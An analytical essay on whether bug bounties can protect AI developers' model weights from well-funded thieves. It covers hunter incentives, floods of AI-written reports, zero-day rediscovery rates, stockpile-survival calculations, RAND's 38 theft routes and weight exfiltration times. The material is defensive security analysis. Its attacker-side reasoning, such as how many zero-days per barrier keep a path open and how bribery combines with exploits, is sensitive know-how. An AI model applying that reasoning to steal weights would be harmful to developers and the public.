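Bug hunters rate money as the most important benefit of their work, but not as the most important reason to choose a particular program. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what influenced them, then had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors and interviewed 24. From the ratings, they estimated that a hunter would rank money above reputation as a benefit about 80 percent of the time. When choosing a program, a hunter would rank scope, meaning which systems and flaws the program accepts, above the reward about 57 percent of the time.

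Hunters prefer a wide scope mainly because it gives them more chances to find something. A developer that leaves its most sensitive systems out of scope may therefore lose some hunters altogether. One interviewee preferred a program with modest rewards because they knew it well and could submit more bugs. Three others looked mainly at the payments for low- and medium-severity flaws because they doubted they would find anything critical. Raising only the maximum reward would matter little to these hunters, but more to the three interviewees who specialised in severe bugs and wanted large rewards for them.

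Among the benefits, money came first, learning a close second, and enjoyment third. Reputation ranked above only gifts such as T-shirts. This casts some doubt on Gal-Or and colleagues' suggestion that companies can save money by offering more public credit, since most hunters may not value credit enough for a company to save much.

The hunters ranked slow or missing responses as their biggest challenge, followed by disappointment with the outcome, for example when a program lowered a bug's severity. Two interviewees said they might not report a possible bug if they expected an argument over scope. According to Gal-Or and colleagues, if a program wrongly downgrades a severe bug with probability φ, the hunter's expected reward, including credit, falls to (1 − φ)(B + r). A 30 percent chance of a downgrade therefore makes a $100,000 bounty worth about as much as a guaranteed $70,000, leaving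 aside what the program pays for the downgraded bug.

The survey offers little evidence about the people a broker would most like to recruit. Only 13 of the 159 hunters who rated the factors called themselves experts, and only 12 earned $75,000 or more a year from bounties. Akgul and colleagues found many of the hunters through their published bug reports, so the sample probably left out people who sell in secret. One hunter, however, said that exploiting bugs becomes more attractive after frustrating dealings with a program.

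### Why hunters leave for new programs

A program's rewards compete with those of newer programs, which still have easy bugs to find. Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries surge in the weeks after a program opens and then decline roughly in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a program receives about 40 percent as many valid bugs in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20 percent as many after a year. Twitter's program was an exception, with discoveries continuing at a nearly constant rate.

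Later bugs earn more on average, but not enough to keep hunters from leaving. In Maillart and colleagues' model, each discovery multiplies the chance of finding another bug by β, which is less than 1, and the reward by Λ. The expected payoff from the next bug shrinks whenever β × Λ is below 1. If the chance falls by 20 percent each time and the reward rises by 10 percent, the expected payoff falls by 12 percent with every bug, and a new program soon offers a better expected payoff.

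To keep its hunters, a company therefore has to raise rewards about as fast as bugs get harder to find. New code also helps, since it brings new bugs, and AI developers release a lot of it. Twelve of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed preferred new programs, but six preferred older ones, partly because older programs have more experience handling reports.

A decline in reports could therefore mean either that the remaining bugs are too hard for the people looking or that those people have left. These explanations have very different implications for an attacker with more time and money.

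### What AI-written reports do to a bounty

A company pays bounties only for valid reports, but it has to check every report. Suppose that checking a report costs $200. If 15 percent of reports are valid, the company spends about $1,300 on checking for each valid one. If only 5 percent are valid, it spends $4,000, before paying any reward. AI makes writing a plausible report almost free, so people can profit from submitting many bad reports even if very few succeed. A higher reward makes submitting bad reports more tempting.

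The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounties at the end of January 2026. They said the rewards tempted people to invent flaws, which led to "overload and abuse" (TechRadar, *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*). According to LWN, lead developer Daniel Stenberg had already tried asking people to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

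Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk submissions were no longer a problem after curl returned to HackerOne in March without a bounty, and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. daily.dev's summary of the post adds that about 15 to 16 percent of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, a return to the earlier rate, and that nearly all reports showed signs of AI assistance. With twice as many reports and a higher share confirmed than during the worst of the flood, curl was probably receiving more than twice as many real vulnerabilities as in 2025, without paying rewards.

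This doesn't mean rewards are useless. AI tools improved over the same months, so curl might have received as many good reports if it had kept paying. Curl is also free software that anyone can download and search for bugs with an AI model, unlike an AI developer's internal servers, which fewer people would spend weeks on without pay.

Google's experience with its open-source program was worse. According to Keverenge, Google said in March 2026 that some AI-generated reports contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a bug. Others identified real coding mistakes, but in code that never runs or where they hardly affect security. Google began to require stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for some less important flaws. These changes were not enough, and on 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in projects such as the Go programming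 language. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were not valid.

During the pause, Google still accepts reports about the supply chain of its open-source software, and some flaws that affect its cloud products may qualify under the cloud program. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Wang and colleagues used the paused program as one of their two comparisons in 2024, when it was still stable enough for that purpose, so the market their results describe may no longer exist.

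### Paying proven hunters more and strangers less

GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its bounty but divided it in two. From 27 July 2026, GitHub (2026) has paid these rewards:

| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public bug bounty rewards by at least half at every level and moved its top rewards to an invitation-only program, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical finding had previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. A hunter qualifies for the invitation-only program with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers without a good enough record on HackerOne can make up to four initial submissions.

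GitHub's approach makes bad reports less profitable while preserving the rewards for researchers who have proved themselves. However, it lowers the reward for a skilled newcomer with a critical bug to $10,000. The loss is small for newcomers who expect to find more bugs, because one critical finding gets them into the better-paid program. Those with only one bug to sell have more reason than before to look for another buyer. Google's 2024 increase worked partly by attracting a few very productive newcomers, and lower public rewards could discourage such people.

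Other programs have changed in similar ways. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws in widely used open-source software, stopped taking new reports because it received too many. Google cut its smaller Chrome rewards but not the largest. It now wants short reports with "concrete proof that a bug exists", according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. GitHub requires a working demonstration and gives merchandise instead of money for minor findings that lead to a fix.

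Requiring proof filters out invented bugs, but it also moves work from the company to the researcher. This narrows the difference between what bounty programs and brokers require, because a researcher who has to build a working exploit to earn the bounty has already done part of the extra engineering needed to sell to a broker.

### More invalid reports, and more valid ones

AI has increased both valid and invalid bug reports. GitHub said earlier in 2026 that legitimate reports had grown alongside a sharp rise in reports with no real security impact. Google's open-source program received mostly invalid reports, while curl received many more valid reports after a period of junk. Keverenge also cites the developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, who said that Google was "completely overwhelmed" by vulnerabilities that AI models had found inside and outside the company.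 SecurityWeek reported that Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025, a record year, despite cutting Chrome rewards. That suggests Google expected more valid findings, though it also raised some Android rewards.

No program described here has published monthly counts of valid and invalid reports, so it's unclear which kind is growing faster. Most reports are probably still invalid, since about five in six were invalid at curl even during its better period. The number of valid reports could also grow without an increase in serious ones, since AI tools may mostly find flaws of moderate importance.

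For a bounty meant to stop a well-funded thief, the greatest harm from the flood of worthless reports may be delay. When a hunter reports a way into an AI developer's servers, the reviewer may have hundreds of worthless reports to read first, and an attacker who knows the same flaw can keep using it in the meantime. Gal-Or and colleagues similarly argue that slow patching reduces what a company gains from learning of a flaw first. A developer with a fixed budget might protect its weights better by hiring more people to check reports and fix flaws than by raising its maximum reward again.

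## Would hunters find the same bugs that attackers hold?

Hunters probably find only a minority of the zero-days that a well-funded attacker holds. Before AI tools could search for bugs, outsiders found and published about 6 percent of one private stockpile in a typical year. AI has probably raised that share a lot for popular open-source software. But an attacker with a dozen zero-days for each barrier can lose most of them and still have a complete path to the weights.

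### Measuring rediscovery

A bounty removes an attacker's zero-day only if a hunter independently finds the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. A well-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could leak a server's private keys. It went unnoticed for about three years until Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it within a few days of each other in 2014.

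Attackers don't publish their stockpiles, so nobody can directly measure how often hunters find the same bugs. Researchers have instead checked how much of a private stockpile later became public, or counted how often two people reported the same flaw to a software maker. The main studies of each kind date from 2017, before language models could find serious bugs, so their rates come from a market that has since changed.

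### A private stockpile

In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They call the group BUSBY and treat it as a stand-in for a state's exploit developers. More than half of the flaws these exploits used were still secret when the data ended in March 2016.

Ablon, in slides also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, explained how they calculated the rate of rediscovery. They divided the 14 years into equal intervals. At the end of each interval they counted how many flaws in the stockpile other people had found and published, removed those and carried the rest forward. The rate is the median share across all the intervals, and it depends heavily on their length:

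| Length of interval | Share of the stockpile that others found and published |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% |
| One year | 5.76% |
| 14 years | 40% |

The yearly shares varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long a flaw stays secret, using the 127 exploits with reliable dates. The average was 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years.

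The stockpile lost flaws slowly, though their average life implies a faster rate than the table shows. If flaws become public at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years means that about 13 percent become public each year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)), more than twice the 5.76 percent in the table. Part of the difference probably arises because the table's figure includes flaws that BUSBY had found only weeks earlier, which outsiders had had little time to find. That figure is also a median, so a few years with many discoveries hardly affect it.

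Not everyone in the trade accepted these figures. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of the broker Exodus Intelligence put the average life at about one year, with a range of one month to three years. With that average, only 37 percent survive a year.

The stockpile offers some support for Brown. Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, though there were only about eight of them, or 4 percent of the collection. RAND's later study of weight theft also notes that attackers can generally keep zero-days they discovered themselves for longer than those they bought. Bounties may therefore hurt states that buy exploits more than states that develop their own.

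### Duplicate reports

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rediscovery rates by counting duplicate reports. They collected records of 2,679 flaws in four open-source products, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate report | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
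| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Some flaws had several duplicates, and one had 11. Herr and colleagues suggest that these flaws may be easier to find.

Serious bugs seem to get fewer duplicate reports. Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 percent of its most severe bugs had duplicates, compared with 28.1 percent in the next tier down. The flaws most useful to a thief may therefore be among the least likely to be found by a second person.

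The counts of duplicates are too low in some ways and too high in others. People rarely report a flaw once a patch is out, so a maker that patches quickly records few duplicates. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta with finding Heartbleed, so the data omit its rediscovery. But some hunters use several names to submit the same bug, which creates false duplicates. For Chrome, Google's automated testing also counts as a separate finder, so some of the overlap is between hunters and Google rather than between two hunters.

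### Why the studies disagree

Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that skilled people had selected for attacks and kept secret, while Herr and colleagues started with flaws that somebody had already reported. A flaw that one hunter has found is probably one that other hunters can find too, so duplicate reports tend to overstate how often hunters find the flaws that attackers hold.

The two groups also search differently. Ablon and Bogart point out that fuzzing, which feeds a program junk data until it crashes, often finds different flaws than reading code does. They add that people who develop exploits in private may be looking for different flaws in the first place.

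The stockpile is the better guide to what a bounty can achieve because it shows how often other people find flaws that an attacker already holds. But 5.76 percent may be too high for bounties alone, since it includes flaws that the makers' own engineers and unpaid researchers found. Herr and colleagues calculate that the sample has only about nine dated exploits a year, and nobody outside the project can check the data. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* says that the stockpile may be unusual, and that the study measures how often flaws become public, not how often a rival finds them in secret. The second limitation matters more for governments deciding whether to keep a flaw secret than for a company running a bounty.

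A little evidence comes from the NSA. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the agency, and somebody else had already discovered one of the five serious flaws in the leak. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on this 20 percent figure because nobody knows how large the NSA's full stock of flaws was.

A low rate of rediscovery could mean that software has few flaws and they are very hard to find, or that it has so many that two people rarely find the same one. Suppose a product has N flaws, all equally easy to find, and hunters find H of them in a year. The chance that they find a particular flaw an attacker holds is H / N. If they find 100 flaws, that chance is 50 percent when the product has 200 and 1 percent when it has 10,000.

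The evidence suggests that software contains many undiscovered bugs. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use always contains undiscovered flaws. The decline in reports that Maillart and colleagues measured also suggests that bounty hunters leave many bugs unfound. If weekly discoveries fall in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since a program launched, the total grows in proportion to t^0.6, so the second year adds about half as many valid bugs as the first. Some of those bugs are in new code, but hunters missed others in the first year.

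### How many zero-days an attacker needs

To reach the weights, an attacker has to get past several barriers, such as a browser's sandbox, an employee's operating system, a hypervisor and the server that stores the model. Suppose there are k barriers and the attacker holds m zero-days for each. Each zero-day has probability s of surviving a year without anyone finding and patching it.

The chance that all m zero-days for one barrier fail is (1 − s)^m, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − s)^m. The attacker needs a survivor at every barrier, so the probability of still having a complete path after a year is

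(1 − (1 − s)^m)^k

Suppose there are four barriers and s = 0.4, which is close to Brown's estimate and far less favorable to the attacker than the BUSBY data. With one zero-day per barrier, the attacker has a 0.4⁴, or about 3 percent, chance of keeping a complete path. The chance rises to 17 percent with two per barrier and 72 percent with five. The last row of the table shows a case in which zero-days do not survive independently.

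| Chance that a zero-day survives a year | 1 per barrier | 2 per barrier | 5 per barrier | 12 per barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 (average life of 6.9 years) | 57% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 17% | 72% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% | 27% |
| 0.7 in half of years, 0.1 in the other half | 12% | 34% | 51% | 63% |

RAND makes a similar point in its study of weight theft by contrasting an attacker who has two zero-days with one who has 50. Intrusion-monitoring software and a modest number of defensive layers can stop the first attacker, but the second can overcome both. In the example, an attacker with two zero-days would need another way past at least two of the four barriers, such as a stolen password. An attacker with 50 would have enough for 12 per barrier. If the developer added a fifth barrier, that attacker would still have ten for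 each and a 97 percent chance of keeping a complete path.

A bounty lowers s. Suppose a generous bounty leads hunters to find a fifth of the zero-days that would otherwise have survived the year, so that s falls from 0.4 to 0.32. The probability of a complete path then falls from 72 to 53 percent for an attacker with five zero-days per barrier, but only from 99 to 96 percent for one with 12.

The formula assumes that each zero-day survives or fails independently of the others, which is unlikely. A maker that rewrites a component can remove every flaw the attacker held there. In the extreme case, all the zero-days for a barrier fail together, and an attacker with five is no better off than an attacker with one.

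The last row of the table shows a different kind of dependence, in which good and bad years affect every zero-day at once. In a bad year, for example, a new AI model might expose flaws in many products. The average survival rate is still 0.4, but the attacker with one zero-day per barrier now has a 12 percent chance of still having a working one for all four barriers, up from 3 percent, because in good years all four often survive. For the attacker with 12 per barrier, the chance falls from 99 percent to 63 percent, because the spares tend to fail in the same year. A large stockpile is therefore less reliable than the simple formula suggests, although still much better than a small one.

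An attacker may also need less than a year. If zero-days fail at a steady rate and 40 percent survive a year, about 93 percent survive any one month. An attacker with a single zero-day for each of four barriers would have a 74 percent chance that all four zero-days still worked after a month. A bounty helps most when the attacker has to wait, for example because the model is still in training.

### What AI has found so far

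Bounty hunters had missed many serious bugs in Firefox, even though Mozilla has run a bounty program for many years and outsiders can read the source code. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. According to HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, the model had scanned about 6,000 files and filed 112 reports. Mythos then found 271 bugs.

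Herr and colleagues' Firefox sample contained 472 high or critical flaws from five years, or about 94 a year. At that rate, the 180 high-severity bugs that Mythos found for one release were almost two years' worth, although Mozilla did not count bugs in exactly the same way. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026.

Any attacker who held one of those 423 flaws lost it once Mozilla's fix reached the target's computer. How much of an attacker's stock this removed depends on how many flaws Firefox had in total, which nobody knows. If all the flaws were equally easy to find, fixing the 271 from Mythos alone would have removed 54 percent of a typical attacker's Firefox zero-days if there were 500 flaws, or about 5 percent if there were 5,000.

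Finding a known type of serious bug has also become very cheap. In *The falling cost of a hack*, the security company Xint describes testing seven widely available models on a critical zero-day in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The bug was not in the models' training data. The best earlier model ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

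This is one bug, and Xint sells AI bug-finding tools. Its researchers also knew there was something to find. A hunter searching all of V8 would also pay for searches that found nothing and for checking false alarms. Even if those costs multiplied the price by 1,000, finding the bug would cost about $4,000, which many individuals could afford.

### Do separate AI searches find the same bugs?

Cheap searches reduce s for attackers' zero-days only if hunters' models find the flaws that attackers hold. Open-source maintainers report that people using AI find many of the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" on its security mailing list from people finding the same bugs with the same tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes him as saying that if someone found a bug with AI, somebody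 else probably had too.

Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws within the embargo period, when maintainers keep a report secret while they prepare a patch. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) pointed out that an honest second finder would send the maintainers a duplicate report, but an attacker might start exploiting the flaw before the embargo ends.

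ROI AI (2026) disagreed in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. The company had sent about a dozen AI-found reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any a duplicate. This is weak evidence against overlap, because even at Herr and colleagues' overall duplicate rate of 12.7 percent, 12 reports would include no duplicates about one time in five. The project also might not have finished checking them.

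An experiment by Anthropic gives a better reason to doubt that all AI searches find the same bugs. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Anthropic asked 45 AI agents to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and gave them a shared forum where they could divide up the work, share tools and check each other's findings. They found many flaws that agents working on separately assigned parts of the code had missed, and the two groups' findings overlapped surprisingly little. The cooperating agents also kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so they do not seem to have been close to running out of flaws to find.

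These observations may be compatible. People who point the same popular tool at the same code with similar instructions will probably find the same easy bugs. Somebody who organises the search differently, or pays for a much longer one, can find others. A well-funded attacker is more likely than most hunters to do either, so the duplicate reports in the Linux kernel's inbox may be weak evidence of what an intelligence agency holds. Nobody has published a direct test, which would compare a recent secret stockpile with the bugs that public models find.

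### The half-day

d'Antoine, of the security company Margin Research, argues that AI has already changed what an exploit buyer is getting. In heavily searched software, the buyer now gets a half-day, which has a shorter expected life than an ordinary zero-day.

The most popular products are the most exposed. According to d'Antoine, many of the best exploit researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they help train models on the software they know best. Buyers also risk paying for an exploit that they already own or that a rival holds. A seller who used another company's AI model to find the flaw may have revealed it to that company.

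d'Antoine does not think half-days are worthless, and her account is an informed prediction rather than a measurement of how long exploits now last. If she is right, s has fallen most for browsers, phones and widely used operating systems. The table shows how much that could matter. At s = 0.1, even an attacker with 12 zero-days per barrier has only a 27 percent chance of still having a complete path after a year.

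Attackers can respond by using exploits sooner, which increases the risk of exposure but gives hunters less time to find the flaw first.

### Attackers search with AI too

The survival formula treats the stockpile as fixed, but a real attacker keeps adding to it. If an attacker finds f new zero-days a year for each barrier and each lasts L years on average, the attacker holds about f × L of them at any time. If discoveries and losses happen at random, the chance of having a complete path at a given moment is

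(1 − e^(−fL))^k

An attacker who finds five exploits a year per barrier, each lasting one year, has a path through four barriers about 97 percent of the time. If AI shortens the exploits' average life to three months and the attacker finds no more than before, this falls to 26 percent. If AI also lets the attacker find 20 a year per barrier, it returns to 97 percent, though the attacker has to replace exploits more often.

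Which side gains more therefore depends on whether AI speeds up attackers' discoveries more than it shortens the useful life of the bugs they find. Defenders have some advantages. For example, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos while working with Mozilla, so Firefox's developers could use it before most attackers could. But Xint's test used models that anyone can buy, and states can run open-weight models without showing their searches to an AI company.

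Attackers also have less to do after they find a flaw. They have to turn it into a working exploit, while the maker has to confirm the report, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. Ablon and Bogart found that BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to develop an exploit, and AI has probably shortened that.

### Code that outsiders cannot read

Anyone can use AI to search the source code of Firefox, Chrome or Linux, but a bounty hunter can usually test only the parts of an AI developer's internal software that are reachable from outside. So thousands of people may be looking for a half-day in Chrome while almost nobody is looking for a flaw in the developer's own model storage.

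Before AI, this difference may not have mattered much. About 60 percent of BUSBY's exploits were for closed-source products. Ablon and Bogart found no clear difference in how long flaws lasted in closed and open software, but their sample was too small to rule out a difference, and cheap AI searches of public code have probably created one since.

The developer can make up for the missing hunters by using AI models to search its own code for bugs. This would give it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't read the code unless they steal it or recruit an insider. A bounty provides little evidence about whether a developer does this, since a company could offer $100,000 whether it searches its code every day or never has.

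Some of the software that AI developers depend on also received little attention in the past. In 2024 RAND noted that researchers kept reporting serious flaws in the drivers that run AI chips, which had no public bounty programs. Flaws in such software may be easier to find and last longer than those in a browser.

The type of flaw may matter too. Fuzzers mainly find errors that make a program crash, because a crash proves that something is wrong. About a third of BUSBY's exploits involved logic errors, such as faulty permission checks, which often don't cause a crash. Language models can read code and look for such errors, but they may need to know what the program is supposed to allow, and outsiders often don't know this about a company's internal system.

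### From a report to a patch

An attacker can keep using a flaw after a hunter reports it, until the patch reaches the target. For open-source software, according to the security company SRLabs, the maintainers have to accept the report, add a fix and release a new version, and then everyone who uses the software has to adopt it. The survival formula should count a zero-day as lost only when the new version is installed on the machines the attacker wants to enter.

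AI has cut the cost of finding flaws much faster than the cost of these later steps. Pesoli and colleagues therefore add the cost of preparing, reviewing and releasing fixes to the cost of each finding that ends in a patch. If a model finds 100 real flaws, and each takes ten hours to fix and five to review, the work takes 1,500 hours, or most of a working year for one person, however little the search cost. A well-staffed software maker can work much faster, as Mozilla did when it made 423 fixes in a month, but many open-source projects have only a few volunteers.

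For browsers, hypervisors and network equipment, an AI developer has to wait for the maker's patch and then install it everywhere. Herr and colleagues note that organisations often delay installing patches for months or longer. If a developer took three months to install updates, an attacker could keep using the flaws it held for that whole period, even if hunters had reported every one of them.

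## Which routes to model weights can a bounty cover?

Bounties cover only a small share of the ways to steal model weights. Of the 38 routes on RAND's list, about six depend on flaws that bounty programs ordinarily pay for, and another 14 partly depend on them. Programs don't pay for reports of the other 18, which include bribery, wiretaps and break-ins, however high their advertised maximum.

### Sorting RAND's 38 routes

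RAND drew up its list from published literature and interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It kept a route if it found evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts said attackers had used it in secret. Attackers therefore already use most of the routes.

In the table, a route counts as covered if it depends on a kind of flaw that an outsider can find, test within ordinary bounty rules and report for money. It counts as partly covered if only some forms of the attack depend on such a flaw. Bounties from software and hardware makers count as well as the AI developer's own. RAND did not classify the routes by bounty coverage.

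| RAND's category | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Individual zero-days | Patched flaws on machines without the update; reported flaws without a full patch; zero-days in bulk | None | Programs pay for new flaws but little or nothing for known ones, and a large stockpile survives the loss of a few |
| Compromising existing credentials | None | Exposed passwords and keys; expanding access after getting in | Social engineering; guessing or cracking passwords | A hunter can report a leaked key but may not trick staff or attack their accounts |
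| Undermining the access control system | Weak encryption or authentication; coding errors | Deliberate backdoors | Secret material, such as a stolen key, that defeats a protocol | A hunter can examine the system but can't see that somebody has stolen its keys |
| Bypassing the main security system | Configuration errors; weaker alternative logins | Less secure copies of the weights | None | A hunter can find what is open to the internet but not a stray copy on an internal machine |
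| AI-specific attacks | Prompts that make a system run code | Flaws in machine-learning software; extracting a model through its public interface | Deliberate tampering with machine-learning suppliers; distillation | Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, needs no flaw |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | None | Side channels, such as timing or radio signals that leak information | Reaching networks cut off from the internet; wiretaps | A hunter can study side channels on their own hardware but not at the developer's site |
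| Physical access | None | Breaking a device's hardware protections | Direct access to systems; planted devices; access to devices elsewhere; evading entry controls; armed break-in; military takeover | A hunter can buy the same chip and attack it at home, but no program invites strangers to break in |
| Supply chain | None | Services and equipment; outside code in the developer's software; vendors with access to information | None | A supplier's own bounty may cover accidental flaws but not deliberate tampering |
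| Human intelligence | None | None | Bribery; extortion; planted job candidates; leverage over the organisation; access the organisation has approved | These attacks need no software flaw |

The classification of several routes is debatable. For example, Google pays a small reward for model theft, while under OpenAI's 2024 rules, research on the disclosure of weights went to an address outside the bounty. But even if all 14 partly covered routes counted as covered, nearly half the routes on the list would still be uncovered.

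The 38 routes differ greatly in how likely they are. For example, a thief is far more likely to try a stolen password than a military takeover. Six out of 38 is therefore not an estimate of the share of attacks a bounty could cover.

RAND's experts largely agreed about the first four categories in the table, which contain five of the six routes that bounties cover. They disagreed widely about physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and nontrivial access to networks, where bounties cover little, though they agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND's scores imply that eight of the 38 routes are feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker, OC4 and OC5.

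A bounty would probably cover even less of the research knowledge behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to what they call algorithmic insights, and a person could pass on some of these insights in a brief conversation.

### Why a gap in one category matters

RAND concludes that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others. Suppose an attacker can try only one method, and has a 30 percent chance of stealing the weights through software flaws and a 25 percent chance by bribing an employee. If a bounty halved the first chance to 15 percent, the attacker would do better to choose bribery. The attacker's chance of success would fall only to 25 percent, and spending more on the bounty would not lower it further.

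Attackers can also combine routes. A zero-day might get them past one barrier and a stolen password past the next. In the earlier example, an attacker had one zero-day for each of four barriers, and each zero-day had a 40 percent chance of surviving the year. The chance of a complete path was about 3 percent. If the attacker also has a 50 percent chance of getting past each barrier by some other means, such as a bribed administrator, the chance of passing one barrier rises to 1 − (0.6 × 0.5), or 70 percent, and the chance of passing all four rises to 24 percent.

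A bounty that removed all those zero-days would reduce the 24 percent to 6 percent, which is still more than twice the risk from zero-days alone. To reduce it further, the developer would have to make the other routes harder.

### What Anthropic's rules exclude

Under its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic pays nothing for compromises that involve an insider, for social engineering, for physical intrusion or for account takeovers, unless it makes an exception. The policy also excludes dependency hijacking, in which an attacker gets malicious code into a package that other software downloads automatically. A worm called Shai-Hulud spread through such packages in September 2025. It compromised more than 500 of them and stole developers' credentials, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

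Anthropic has good legal reasons for these limits. A company can give permission to test only what it controls. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its judgment, follow the policy in good faith, but it can't make that promise for an employee's email provider, a supplier or a prosecutor. A researcher who bribed an engineer to test the company's defences could be committing a crime even if the policy allowed it.

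Offering bounties for these attacks could also be unsafe. A hijacked package could infect other organisations that use it, and a guard might injure somebody who broke into a data centre. An open invitation to deceive staff would help real spies, who could claim to be bounty hunters if caught. Developers can test these routes more safely by hiring a known team under a contract that specifies whom and what it may attack.

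Bounties pay nothing for reports about excluded routes, however high the advertised maximum. If Anthropic raised its reported maximum from $10,000 to $10 million, someone who learned that a foreign agency was bribing an engineer still could not claim any of it under the published rules. Anthropic would presumably want to know, but it would be relying on that person's goodwill or on a separate system for reporting insiders.

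Anthropic also limits rewards for flaws that are already public. It excludes widely publicised zero-days that have no patch, or whose patch is less than 30 days old. Under another rule in the same policy, it decides case by case when a patch is less than seven days old, so hunters can't be sure what to expect in the first week. A grace period is reasonable, because the company's own staff should already be installing the patch and hundreds of hunters might report the same missing update, but attackers can use the flaw throughout that month.

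The rules also exclude people who are on sanctions lists or live in countries under US sanctions. Some capable researchers therefore have no legal way to sell a flaw to Anthropic, though they may be able to sell it to their own government.

### How far a hunter may go

Even on the routes a bounty covers, hunters test mainly the start of an attack. Anthropic's hunters must stop once they have proved a flaw, and they may not download or keep any data. They may combine several vulnerabilities in one report if needed to show the impact, but a hunter who gets into a server can't then spend a month looking for the weights.

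The last step of a theft is sending the weights out, which can be difficult because a frontier model's weights can take up terabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already broken into a server that runs the model and can read the unencrypted weights. This attacker has no physical access to the server, so they have to send the weights out over its network, and part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

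If the weights take up 2 terabytes and an attacker can send out 100 megabits a second, the transfer would take about 44 hours. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size first would cut that to about 11 hours. Whether the developer would notice in that time depends on its monitoring and its limits on outgoing traffic. Bounty hunters are not allowed to test these defenses by sending out real weights.

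Bounty results don't show how good a developer's internal defences are. A developer with excellent internal defences might still pay many bounties for flaws in its website, while one that pays very few might have nothing to stop an intruder who got past the login page.

### What intruders use

In two large collections of real intrusions, software exploits are the most common way in, but routes that bounties mostly miss are about as common. Verizon studied more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the investigations that Google's security firm Mandiant carried out in 2025.

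| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant | Does a bounty cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% | Partly, since many of the flaws are already known |
| Phishing by email (Verizon also counts text messages) | 16% | 6% | No |
| Deceiving somebody in conversation, often by phone | 6% | 11% | No |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | Partly, if a hunter finds them exposed |
| Access gained through an earlier compromise | Not listed | 10% | Rarely |

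Mandiant's 9 percent figure for stolen credentials comes from SecurityWeek. In each sample, the routes other than exploits total about 35 percent, slightly more than exploits. The categories in the two samples do not match exactly, and neither column adds up to 100 percent.

Stolen credentials matter more than the table suggests, because intruders often use them after they first get in. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39 percent of breaches. Its figures for how intruders first get in leave out breaches caused by mistakes and by people who misused their own access, so they don't measure how often insiders are the route. Insiders played some part in 12 percent of all breaches, often by accident.

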